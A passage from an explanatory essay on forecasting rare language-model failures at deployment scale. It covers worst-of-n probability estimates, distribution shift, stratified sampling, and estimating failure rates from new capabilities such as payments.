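Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast without fitting a curve. They estimated the failure probability of each test query, counted the share at or below a threshold τ, and calculated

Pr[ worst of n queries > τ ] = 1 − Pr[ p(x) ≤ τ ]ⁿ

If 1% of the test queries exceed τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will. The method adds no assumption about the shape of the tail, but if no test query exceeds τ, the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. Its forecasts matched the held-out queries well, although these came from the same pool of Grok-3 rewrites as the test queries.

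A zero estimate is also hard to evaluate, because common scoring rules for rare events become infinite or undefined at zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. In tests on small models, the paper's own method often beat the strongest alternative when both errors were penalised equally, but methods that tend to overestimate did better when the penalties differed. A developer worried about a catastrophic failure would probably want to penalise underestimates more.

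Other recent work improves the estimate of p(x) itself. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often a model produces a rare failure on a fixed input, and describes this as complementary to studying how risk grows with more queries. Even with a very accurate p(x), the evaluator still has to estimate how often users will send x.

### When the new queries come from elsewhere

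Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and say they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks, but note that a beta test can't account for changes over time. They also suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, which would make them less vulnerable to a shift in the distribution.

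The covering argument gives a rough estimate of how much a change in distribution can raise the failure probability of the worst query. If no query is more than k times as likely in deployment as in the test, then the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds any given threshold is also at most k times as large. The worst of 1,000 deployment queries should therefore be no worse than the forecast for 1,000k test queries. In the example above with k = 100, the relevant row is 100,000 queries, and the forecast failure probability rises from 1% to 13%. A hundredfold shift can account for two of the three orders of magnitude over which Jones and colleagues tested their method.

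A forecast can be further off when the test is missing a kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such forecasts, considers tasks drawn from a common group and a rare one. If the test includes no rare tasks, the fitted line describes only the common group, even though the deployment may contain rare ones. If rare tasks make up 0.1% of both the test and deployment distributions, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of missing them all, while a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly include some. If their share of the test distribution is only 0.01%, the chance of missing them rises to about 90%, and if it is zero, every test misses them. The paper treats bad luck in sampling and a shift in the distribution as two ends of one continuum. In both cases, the line can fit the test data very well.

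Recent data should help when the input distribution shifts gradually. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that recent evaluations and time-series forecasts predict later performance better than benchmark scores pooled over time, and lead to better choices between models. This evidence is about general performance, not rare failures.

### Failures that no weighting recovers

Reweighting cannot account for a failure that the test never observed, because zero times any weight is zero. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million will probably miss it. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of deployment simulation could skew the sample towards likely failures and then correct for the resulting bias, as stratified sampling does.

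Stratified sampling works only if the evaluator knows roughly where to look, because otherwise there is no stratum to sample. Suppose every failure occurs in conversations about one known subject, which make up 0.01% of traffic, and the failure rate within that subject is one in 1,000. A test of 3,000 of those conversations would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Collecting them would mean scanning about 30 million logged conversations, but a classifier that uses little compute can scan the prompts. The model and grader, which use much more, need to process only the 3,000.

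New tools violate the support condition, because old prompts contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do. Williams and colleagues warn that even stratified sampling would not be enough for rare risks that come from a model's new abilities and that the old prompts don't trigger often enough.

The evaluator then has to estimate the missing part separately. Suppose a new model can make payments for its users. If payment requests might make up 2% of future traffic and the model fails on 0.5% of generated payment scenarios, they would add 100 failures per million queries. That is about nine times the failure rate of all the traffic the model already handles in the opening example. The estimate depends on a guess about usage and on how well the generated scenarios match what users will ask.
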